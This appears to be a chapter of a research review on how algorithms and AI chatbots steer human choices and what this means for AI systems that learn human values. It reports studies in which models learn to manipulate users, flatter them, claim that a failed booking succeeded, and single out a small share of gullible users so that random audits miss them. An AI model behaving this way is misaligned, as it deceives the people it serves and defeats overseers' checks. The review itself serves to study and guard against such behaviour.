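Giving reasons made the error persist here, which is a problem for procedures that treat reasons as a safeguard. Better analytical skills helped people notice the changes, but being more involved in politics did not. The method requires a false record of what the person said. An AI assistant that keeps notes on a user's views and reads them back to her could supply one, through deception or a careless summary. A designer could guard against this by showing her the original wording.

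### Reflecting with a chatbot

An AI adviser can influence moral judgements without falsifying anything. An early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) showed people one of its answers before asking them to judge a trolley case. People's judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

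The participants read a single piece of advice, which is very different from an extended conversation in which an AI helps someone work through her values. The chatbot was also far weaker than current models and had no goal of persuading anyone. Its effect is better seen as evidence of what careless assistance can do than as an estimate of what an AI optimized to persuade could achieve.

### From one step to any conclusion

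These effects are hard to compare because some experiments count people and others count answers. Still, pointing out a conflict with an accepted rule seems to have the smallest effect. It accounts for about 27 percentage points of the repairs in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment and 14 in the online replication, after subtracting the rate at which people obeyed the rules' absurd opposites. A direct argument shifted the judgements of 38% or 53% of its readers, depending on the side it took. People failed to notice a falsified answer about half the time.

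A steerer would have to chain many such steps to reach an arbitrary conclusion. Armstrong's imagined slide from altruism to destroying all life took six changes of values. If the argument for each change persuaded 53% of the people who had accepted the previous change, the share Savage's argument persuaded, only about 2% would make all six changes (0.53⁶ ≈ 0.022). The real share could be lower, because Savage's argument concerned a puzzle about money and Armstrong's last step involves killing everyone. It could also be higher, because an optimizer could try a second argument on anyone who rejected the first and tailor each argument to the person.

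We can't tell which from the experiments, because none of them involved more than a step or two. They support the weak claim well. They also give some support to the middle one, since people with settled opinions shifted as much as the rest and some came to defend what they had just rejected. To test the strong claim, researchers would have to start from something like the refusal to push the man and keep trying to change it for weeks.

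## Experiments in which algorithms steer human choices

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose an anchor, an order or an argument in advance and used it on everyone in a group. An optimizer could search far more possibilities and adapt to each person's responses. Several teams have built programs that do this, some for simple games and others for conversations about money, health and politics.

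### Choosing when the rewards arrive

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition based on a game in which a player chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice she learns whether it earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have. The game's designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, and decides only on which turns they fall. The designer tries to make her choose one option, the target, as often as possible. An unbiased player would choose it about half the time.

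To take advantage of players' first impressions, a designer might put the target option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. Dan and Loewenstein compared this with what they call choice engineering, which uses a quantitative model of choice to search the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules. They tested both approaches on simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a player estimates each option's payoff from experience and usually picks the one with the higher estimate.

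| How the designer placed the rewards | Choices that went to the target |
| --- | --- |
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Best schedule for the right model, fixed in advance | 64% |
| Program built on the right model, reacting to each choice | 70% |
| Best schedule for a wrong model, fixed in advance | 53% |
| Program built on a wrong model, reacting to each choice | 52% |

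When its model of the player was wrong, even a program that could react to every choice did worse than the simple rule about first impressions.

In the competition, 3,521 people played for one cent per reward. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) explain in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that they based the entry that influenced players most on the idea that people like regularity, without using a quantitative model of choice. At first, every second click on the target earned a reward. Later it took three clicks, then four, then five, so the player kept having a new pattern to discover. If she tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she committed to the target again. The program placed the other option's rewards on turns when she was likely to choose the target, and saved any that remained for the end. The 262 people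 who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time.

The competition's organizers nevertheless concluded that quantitative models had worked best (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*). The disagreement may arise because the competition had two tracks, one for schedules fixed in advance and one for programs that react to the player, and the pattern-based program reacts. Both approaches depended on accurate knowledge of how people choose, but the pattern-based entry shows that this knowledge needn't be expressed as an equation.

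If a value learner assumed that these players were Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1, it would infer from their choices that the target was worth 0.84 more to them than the other option (the natural logarithm of 69.8/30.2), although both had the same number of rewards. But the players wanted cents throughout, so their preferences weren't inconsistent and the program didn't change them. The program put the other option's rewards where players would miss them, so the target did pay off more often when they tried it. Because the program steered players by controlling their evidence, a value learner could reduce the error by taking into account what each player had seen.

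The players had little reason to notice. They earned about 25 rewards on average, as many as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, so being drawn to the pattern cost a typical player about three cents.

### An adversary trained against a simulated player

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played a game under ordinary schedules. They then trained a second neural network, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against this simulated player and rewarding it each time the player chose the target. When 157 new people played the same game against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player.

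The adversary could be trained on records of ordinary behaviour, without interacting with real people. In simulations, it typically began by assigning rewards to the target option several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, it rewarded her only occasionally, and assigned the other option's rewards while she wasn't choosing that option. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other option, so the adversary put a reward on the other option immediately after that try, when they were unlikely to find it.

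These tactics were specific to the kind of player the adversary was trained on. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained on Q-learning players against the network that imitated people, only 58.1% of choices went to the target. The adversary trained on that network reached only 55.2% against Q-learning players. When it was used on real people, with full control over the timing of rewards, three in ten choices still went to the other option.

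They also tested the method on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. The effect was small. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake.

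The other task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to give to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to give back. One adversary played the partner and was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary was designed to equalize the two players' earnings, and it left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did. The same method can therefore serve selfish or benevolent aims, and the player sees only the repayments.

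In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the two-option game and the key-pressing task to see how an adversary changes behaviour over time. They fitted a neural network with four internal units to people's choices and used it to calculate fixed points, the tendencies a person would settle into if the same thing kept happening. When rewards failed to come, the fixed point rose from −0.24 in log-odds in ordinary play, which means choosing one of the options 44% of the time, to 1.11 against the adversary, or 75%. The adversary had changed how people responded to going unrewarded, as well as their choices on particular turns.

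People's fixed points in ordinary conditions also predicted how susceptible they were to steering, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent beforehand, which is surprising if steering works best on people who are torn. Replicating the result in a new group would make it more convincing, because people with extreme scores on a first measurement tend to move back towards the average even without steering.

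George and colleagues propose using these fixed points to audit companies that control rewards. An auditor would fit the small network to a company's records of user behaviour, calculate each user's fixed point, and flag those that had drifted outside the natural range. This would need records from people who had not been steered, which may be hard to find for a service that has always optimized its rewards. Users' habits can also drift without any steering. A company could also use the same calculation to find its most susceptible users.

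An attacker may not need data about people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slight changes to photographs that cause image-recognition networks to misclassify them also influence people. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They could take as long as they wanted, and they picked the version that the networks scored as more catlike a few percentage points more often than chance. The photographs were nearly identical, so participants had almost nothing else to go on, and the changes would hardly have mattered if one photograph had shown an actual cat.

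### Explanations, summaries and advice

Programs can also steer people by changing how an AI explains its advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin showed people an AI's predictions on four kinds of question, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, along with scores for how much each fact about the case had contributed to the prediction. They trained a network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, then used it to compute false scores meant to push people towards chosen answers. The AI's predictions stayed the same, and the false scores still had to support them.

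One version was designed to make decisions less fair, for instance by making black defendants seem more likely to reoffend and white defendants less likely. Decisions became less fair on at least one of two measures in three of the four tasks. Another version was designed to make decisions more accurate, and its false scores did so in three tasks. In both versions, people rated the false explanations about as transparent and useful as real ones. The networks had predicted only 65–79% of people's decisions correctly, so a fairly rough model of people was enough to steer their decisions.

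Algorithms can also steer choices without an attacker. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summary was more positive. A value learner that treated those purchases as evidence of what customers wanted would partly be measuring the effect of the chatbot's wording.

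In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate manipulation in conversation. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For someone who wanted a fitness tracker on a budget, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much and one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

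| GPT-4o's instructions | Purchases | Emotional difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secretly promote a harmful option | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Do so with a list of manipulation techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the version with only a hidden aim. These figures would reduce the difference from 33 percentage points to about 27, which is still large. The list of techniques made no difference to how often people switched, so an attacker may only need to give a model a hidden aim. More than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative version still described it as helpful.

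Participants chose among unbranded products for an imaginary person, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. They would probably have been more careful with their own money. The manipulation misled participants about which option would meet the imaginary person's needs, but didn't change those needs. Participants were harder to sway on emotional difficulties than on purchases, and Sabour and colleagues think this may be because participants relied more on their own intuitions about emotional difficulties.

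### Persuasion about health, money and politics

Results were less uniform in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with some apparent stakes. It included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investments, or one of two food supplements. Some participants talked to a version that was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had a hidden aim but was instructed not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

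On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. They also made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate part of a bonus. On investments, both versions made people more likely to stake a bonus they could have kept. On supplements, neither version significantly affected what people were willing to do, and the one without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

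The instructions to manipulate raised the share of responses that contained a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy conversations. But more frequent manipulation wasn't consistently more successful. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is harmless just because it failed to move people on one subject or seldom uses manipulative techniques.

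In the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

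They also tested a method very similar to the adversary in the two-option game. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, but only about 0.6 points to that of models from the leading companies. Giving the chatbot information about the individual, such as her age, politics and reasons for her opinion, added only 0.43 points, although a model of the particular player was valuable in the game.

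The chatbot was most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. This shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. To some extent, an extrapolation procedure should change opinions this way. But the chatbot chose which facts people heard, and the methods that made it more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Someone's new opinion could therefore look better informed than her old one but be based partly on false claims.

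### When actions and opinions come apart

AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions, and both are evidence about what people want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

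The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Focusing on information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, though still by 16.2 points. A version that could combine all the strategies increased them by 23.7 points.

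This gives an optimizer another way to exploit a value learner. The optimizer can get people to act without changing their minds much if the learner relies on what they do, or give them selected facts if the learner relies on what they say they believe.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This fits the weak claim that steering can bring out only what was already there. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't support it, which supports the middle claim more than most of the laboratory experiments do. But becoming somewhat more sympathetic to nuclear disarmament is a much smaller change than adopting values one would have found repugnant.

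### How far repetition might go

Most of these programs did not change people's aims. Political opinions are closer to a person's values, but a 10-point shift would only move someone's rating of a policy from 20 to 30, which still counts as opposition.

Repeated conversations might shift her opinion further. Suppose each one moves her 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each conversation levels off at about 17 points, because 10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7. With one a week, if the shift fades at a steady rate, about 81% of it remains a week later, and the total levels off at about 52 points. That would take her from 20 to 72, or from opposition to clear support.

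The weekly figure is probably too high. It assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, although she would have heard most of the arguments by then. It also assumes that the effect fades steadily over the month, when much of it may disappear in the first few days. But small changes in these assumptions determine whether she ends up for or against the policy, and a single conversation can't show which assumptions are right. An assistant she used every day, which learned from her feedback which replies worked, would have many more opportunities to influence her than either calculation allows.

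## Simulated and deployed systems that learn from user behaviour

Researchers gave each program in the persuasion trials a conclusion to argue for, but a recommender or chatbot that learns from its users usually has none. It learns which videos people finish or which replies they like, and it steers people only when doing so leads them to finish more videos or like more replies. Such a system is riggable in the sense of the earlier theorems, because its own actions affect the behaviour it learns from.

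Suppose a woman means to go to bed at eleven, but a video app records that she watched cooking videos until one. At least three explanations fit the record:

- The app exploited an inconsistency. By day she prefers sleep to videos, at midnight she prefers videos to sleep, and the app shows its most gripping videos at midnight.
- The app changed her preference. After a year of its videos, she cares more about cooking than about sleep at any time of day.
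- The app measured the wrong thing. She fell asleep at eleven with the phone still playing.

A better sensor would solve the last problem, but the other two require someone to decide whether her daytime or midnight preference counts, and whether last year's or this year's does.

### A recommender that knows its user's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for the same user from 1,000 new ones. It scores a point if she watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features she might care about, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers, for her tastes and for the tricks that work on her. She finishes the video with probability

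e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Here Δ_R is the distance between the video's features and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. If both squared distances are 0.1, she finishes the video 82% of the time. If Δ_R² stays at 0.1 but the tricks suit her less well, so that Δ_p² is 0.8, she finishes it 41% of the time.

Watching a video gives a user 10 − 100Δ_R² points of value, and doing something else gives her 0. The video is worth her time only if Δ_R² is below 0.1, and the tricks don't change that. Gorman and Armstrong compared five systems, averaging the results over 150 users. Four pick the video the user is most likely to finish, and the fifth picks the one that best suits her tastes.

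| System | Videos finished | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows nothing at first | Under 40% at first, then rising | A loss |
| Knows her tastes | Between the first and fourth systems | A smaller loss, which grows as it learns her weaknesses |
| Knows her weaknesses | Same as the system that knows her tastes | A larger loss, which shrinks as it learns her tastes |
| Knows both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
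| Serves her tastes | About 46% | About +3 |

Several of these results follow from the modelling choices. Tastes and weaknesses enter the formula in the same way, so knowing either is equally useful for getting videos watched. The fifth system ignores tricks, so it could hardly have done better than 46%. If all the numbers vary evenly between 0 and 1, the user would finish only 47% of videos that matched her tastes perfectly. The loss of 2.4 points depends on what else she could do with her time. If a perfect video were worth 14 points instead of 10, the fully informed system would leave her better off than no video at all.

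Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values. In the simulation, this depends on the normative assumption that tricks such as cliffhangers are worth nothing to the user, which someone who enjoys cliffhangers might dispute.

Her tastes never change in the simulation, which rules out the second explanation. The other two both apply, because finished videos are a poor measure of what she values and the tricks make that measure worse. A measure can also be wrong without tricks. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment on a real recommender in which some clicks came from people struggling to find what they wanted. A system that maximized clicks would encourage more of that struggling.

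In a further version, the system learned one of her ten numbers each time she gave up on a video. At first it did about as badly as the system with none of the numbers, but it soon did almost as well as the one with all ten. If a company's viewing records already contain its users' weaknesses, it may therefore not need to study them deliberately.

### Recommenders that change what users like

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change. They represented each user's taste and each video as a direction. A video has the most value to a user when the two directions match, no value when they are at right angles, and negative value when they are opposite. Tastes drift towards what users expect to see, as someone might take an interest in football because every channel shows it.

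The study compared a recommender that looked one step ahead with one that planned over a longer period. Because the researchers had programmed the simulated users, they could score the recommendations against any preferences they chose.

| Tastes used for scoring | One step ahead | Longer period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
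| Those she would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The recommender that planned further ahead got more engagement by shifting users' tastes into a narrow range. Its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The recommender that planned less far ahead shifted tastes in the same direction, but by less.

This is a clear case of changed preferences, but Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up that would reveal the incentive. They made users choose less randomly when their tastes lay near two particular directions, and predictable users are easier to engage. They acknowledge that real settings may lack this feature. Within the model, the result supports the middle claim about steering, since users acquired tastes they hadn't had, but not the strong claim, because the recommender had an incentive to move them only to where engagement was highest.

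A company can't observe its users' true tastes, so the researchers also estimated them from records of what users saw and chose. Even with the correct formula for how tastes produce choices, the estimated value of the longer-period recommender, judged by users' original tastes, was 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. An auditor relying on that estimate would have thought users were getting something they had originally wanted.

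### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Carroll later worked on a similar experiment with language models, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to produce more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users. Llama had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

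The same training method produced cases that fit different explanations.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned | Closest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user feels tempted to take drugs or steal | To encourage the temptation | Exploited inconsistency, if the user also wants to resist |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user tries it, enjoys it and gives better ratings | Changed preference |
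| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | Wrong measure |
| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly with the user's apparent opinion | Wrong measure, if the user wanted a good answer |

The traveller whose booking failed is perfectly consistent. She wants a ticket, and she gives a thumbs-up because she believes she has one.

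Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first setting easy to influence. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when those details didn't describe them as gullible. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (unwarranted flattery or agreement). An auditor reading conversations at random would need to read 149 for a 95% chance of finding at least one vulnerable user.

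Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward harmful advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that a chatbot can find such people even when they are uncommon. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable, so slower forms of manipulation remain largely untested.

### The GPT-4o update

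OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided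 with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's explanation is mostly that it measured the wrong thing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. An exploited inconsistency in users' preferences could also explain what happened, since someone can enjoy each flattering reply and still not want an assistant that flatters. To establish that, OpenAI would have to show that the same people approved of the replies and later objected to the assistant, which its account doesn't do. The people who complained may never have liked the replies. A change in preferences seems the least likely explanation, because users had the update for only a few days. It is also unclear from the account how much the ratings contributed, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data.

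### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on behaviour for much longer. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

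Users rated the tweets chosen for engagement 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed. But they rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

Clicks and survey answers are two ways of measuring what someone wants, much like the choices and prices in the experiments on bets. The ranking exploits an inconsistency if a user can't resist an angry tweet that she would rather not see. But if she replies only to correct a falsehood, and Twitter counts her reply as interest, Twitter has mismeasured what she wants. Milli and colleagues compared the feeds at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the ranking had changed anyone's political tastes. The chronological feed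 is also a flawed baseline for detecting such a change, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

The survey answers may also be biased. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by those answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A designer who replaces clicks with surveys would therefore be choosing one set of preferences over another, and some users might not endorse the result if they saw what it left out.

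### Sycophancy in 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases.

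In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. A system trained on such ratings would learn to take the user's side.

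This experiment compared two AIs with each other, so the gap could mean that flattery raised people's conviction, or that criticism lowered it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to separate the two because it included an assistant with no special instructions. In that study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four personalities of GPT-5.4-mini. The personality had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the most objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the ordinary one. This fits the view that criticism explains part of the gap, although the ordinary version was itself fairly sycophantic.

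When challenged on factual questions, the objective version kept to the truth 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic. Yet people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. These ratings don't establish that people's preferences are inconsistent, even though people often say in surveys that they want AI to be truthful, because the surveys and the experiment involved different people. In a separate test with 198 people, the objective version's feedback on their emails didn't lead to detectably better writing. If it was less pleasant and no more useful for the task, it was reasonable to rate it lower.

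The way developers collect ratings can also affect what a model learns. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three datasets of human judgements about pairs of AI replies. They measured agreeableness preference as how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. When a user had made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. A developer could therefore make a model more or less agreeable by choosing between two respectable datasets. The gap between the datasets resembles a preference reversal, but different people judged different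 conversations, so each person could still be consistent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased sycophancy too, with inappropriate agreement rising by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Giving the models conversations with somebody else also raised it, so they weren't just tailoring their answers to the user.

Some sycophancy may not come from people's ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models probably picked up most of their sycophancy from ordinary text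 and example answers, without exploiting inconsistencies in people's preferences. But developers trained these models on fixed, published datasets, so the result doesn't show what happens when a company keeps optimizing for live ratings, as OpenAI had begun to do.

### Why usage records rarely settle the cause

The largest study of real conversations illustrates how little researchers can learn about causes from usage records. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more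 thumbs-up than average.

In about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them when the conversation ended. In about 50 others, users sent personal messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and many regretted it. Users rated conversations in which they adopted false beliefs above average, but gave much lower ratings to those in which they acted against their values. Ratings were therefore of some use in detecting harm that users noticed, but they made unnoticed harm look like success.

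Even the regretted messages have more than one explanation. A user might have wanted to send an angry message at midnight but not in the morning, which would make her preferences inconsistent. Or the message might never have expressed what she wanted to say, and she sent it because she trusted the AI's judgement. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they usually couldn't see what a user had wanted the week before or what she thought of the message a month later. They also didn't know how she would have rated a different reply.

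Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people may also leave fewer ratings about such mistakes, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the remaining ratings.

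Companies can do better by randomly assigning people to different systems and asking them the same questions before and afterwards. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the feed for up to three months had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side. This is evidence against a large average change in attitudes, but it does not rule out the targeted influence that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. If a system shifted 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and no one else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change, and the average still wouldn't show which users had changed.

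## Safeguards and the evidence for each

A company that can't tell which users its system has steered can't easily correct the problem afterwards. Audits like the one George and colleagues propose may catch some cases, but it would be better to build value learners that are hard to steer. If a machine learns what a person would have wanted had it never been turned on, it provably can't manipulate the result, but someone still has to decide which of the person's conflicting answers counts.

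### Acting only on what holds in every frame

A designer could act only where a person's answers agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a version of this rule for economists judging whether a change makes someone better off. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and the frame. They count the time of a choice as part of the frame, along with things like defaults, labels and anchors.

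Suppose the tenant prefers flat C to A, A to B, and B to C. She picks C when an agent offers her all three at once, and the way the options are framed doesn't change any of these choices.

| Comparison | Choice from the two | Choice from all three | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C and A | C | C | C P* A |
| A and B | A | C | A P* B |
| B and C | B | C | Undecided |

An assistant that makes only unambiguous improvements would move her from A to C and then stop. It wouldn't swap C for B, because she once picked C when B was available.

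P* never forms a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it did, and an agent offered her every option in the cycle at once. Whichever one she picked, the cycle would contain another that she unambiguously chooses over it, so she couldn't have picked it. The argument requires the assistant to know what she would choose from larger menus. If it knew only her choices between pairs of flats, the P* it inferred could still contain a cycle.

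Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling anyone's choices. Any rule that ranks a pair that P* leaves unranked will sometimes imply that a person had a better option than the one she chose.

This safeguard leaves much undecided. If pricing counts as a frame, the people who chose clean air but put a higher price on the computer have no unambiguous preference between the two. An anchor might also be able to move one student's price for a keyboard from $16 to $56, the group averages in Ariely's experiment. If so, an assistant could safely buy her the keyboard for $15 and refuse it at $57, but would have no guidance in between. It could still learn that she prefers the keyboard to the trackball, if she does so whatever the anchor.

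Ordinary carelessness makes this worse. Suppose someone picks her favourite 95% of the time in every frame. Over 20 frames, she has only a 36% chance of picking it every time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so the rule would usually discard a preference she holds firmly.

A designer could relax the rule and say that x beats y if she chooses y less than 5% of the time when x is available. This would still exclude any cycle of 20 or fewer options. If an agent offered her every option in such a cycle at once, she would choose each less than 5% of the time, so the probabilities would add up to less than 100%, which is impossible. A higher threshold would allow shorter cycles. At 40%, the diner whose ranking of soup, pasta and curry changes with her mood would have a cycle of three.

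P* provably protects the evidence against an optimizer that can only choose frames. But an optimizer can easily make the assistant do nothing, because under the strict rule it only has to find one frame in which the person once chose differently. P* also does not protect against an optimizer that changes what the person wants in every frame. For example, once Bob is a thorough conspiracy theorist, he will choose conspiracy videos however the app presents them.

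The remaining weak point is the list of choices that count. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if every conceivable situation counted, conflicts between choices might leave almost no basis for judging welfare, so they let the analyst exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. Whoever chooses the exclusions can decide the unresolved cases, such as the choice between clean air and the computer. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer agreed with all his earlier positions on how to judge welfare.

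The economist Robert Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux in 2016, argued that psychology gives no reason to believe that people have a rational inner self. Their objection applies to drawing up the list by keeping the choices that such a self would make. Behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the agent would choose without the shell. But someone who reasons perfectly might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. If so, removing her errors won't reveal whether she really wants the cake.

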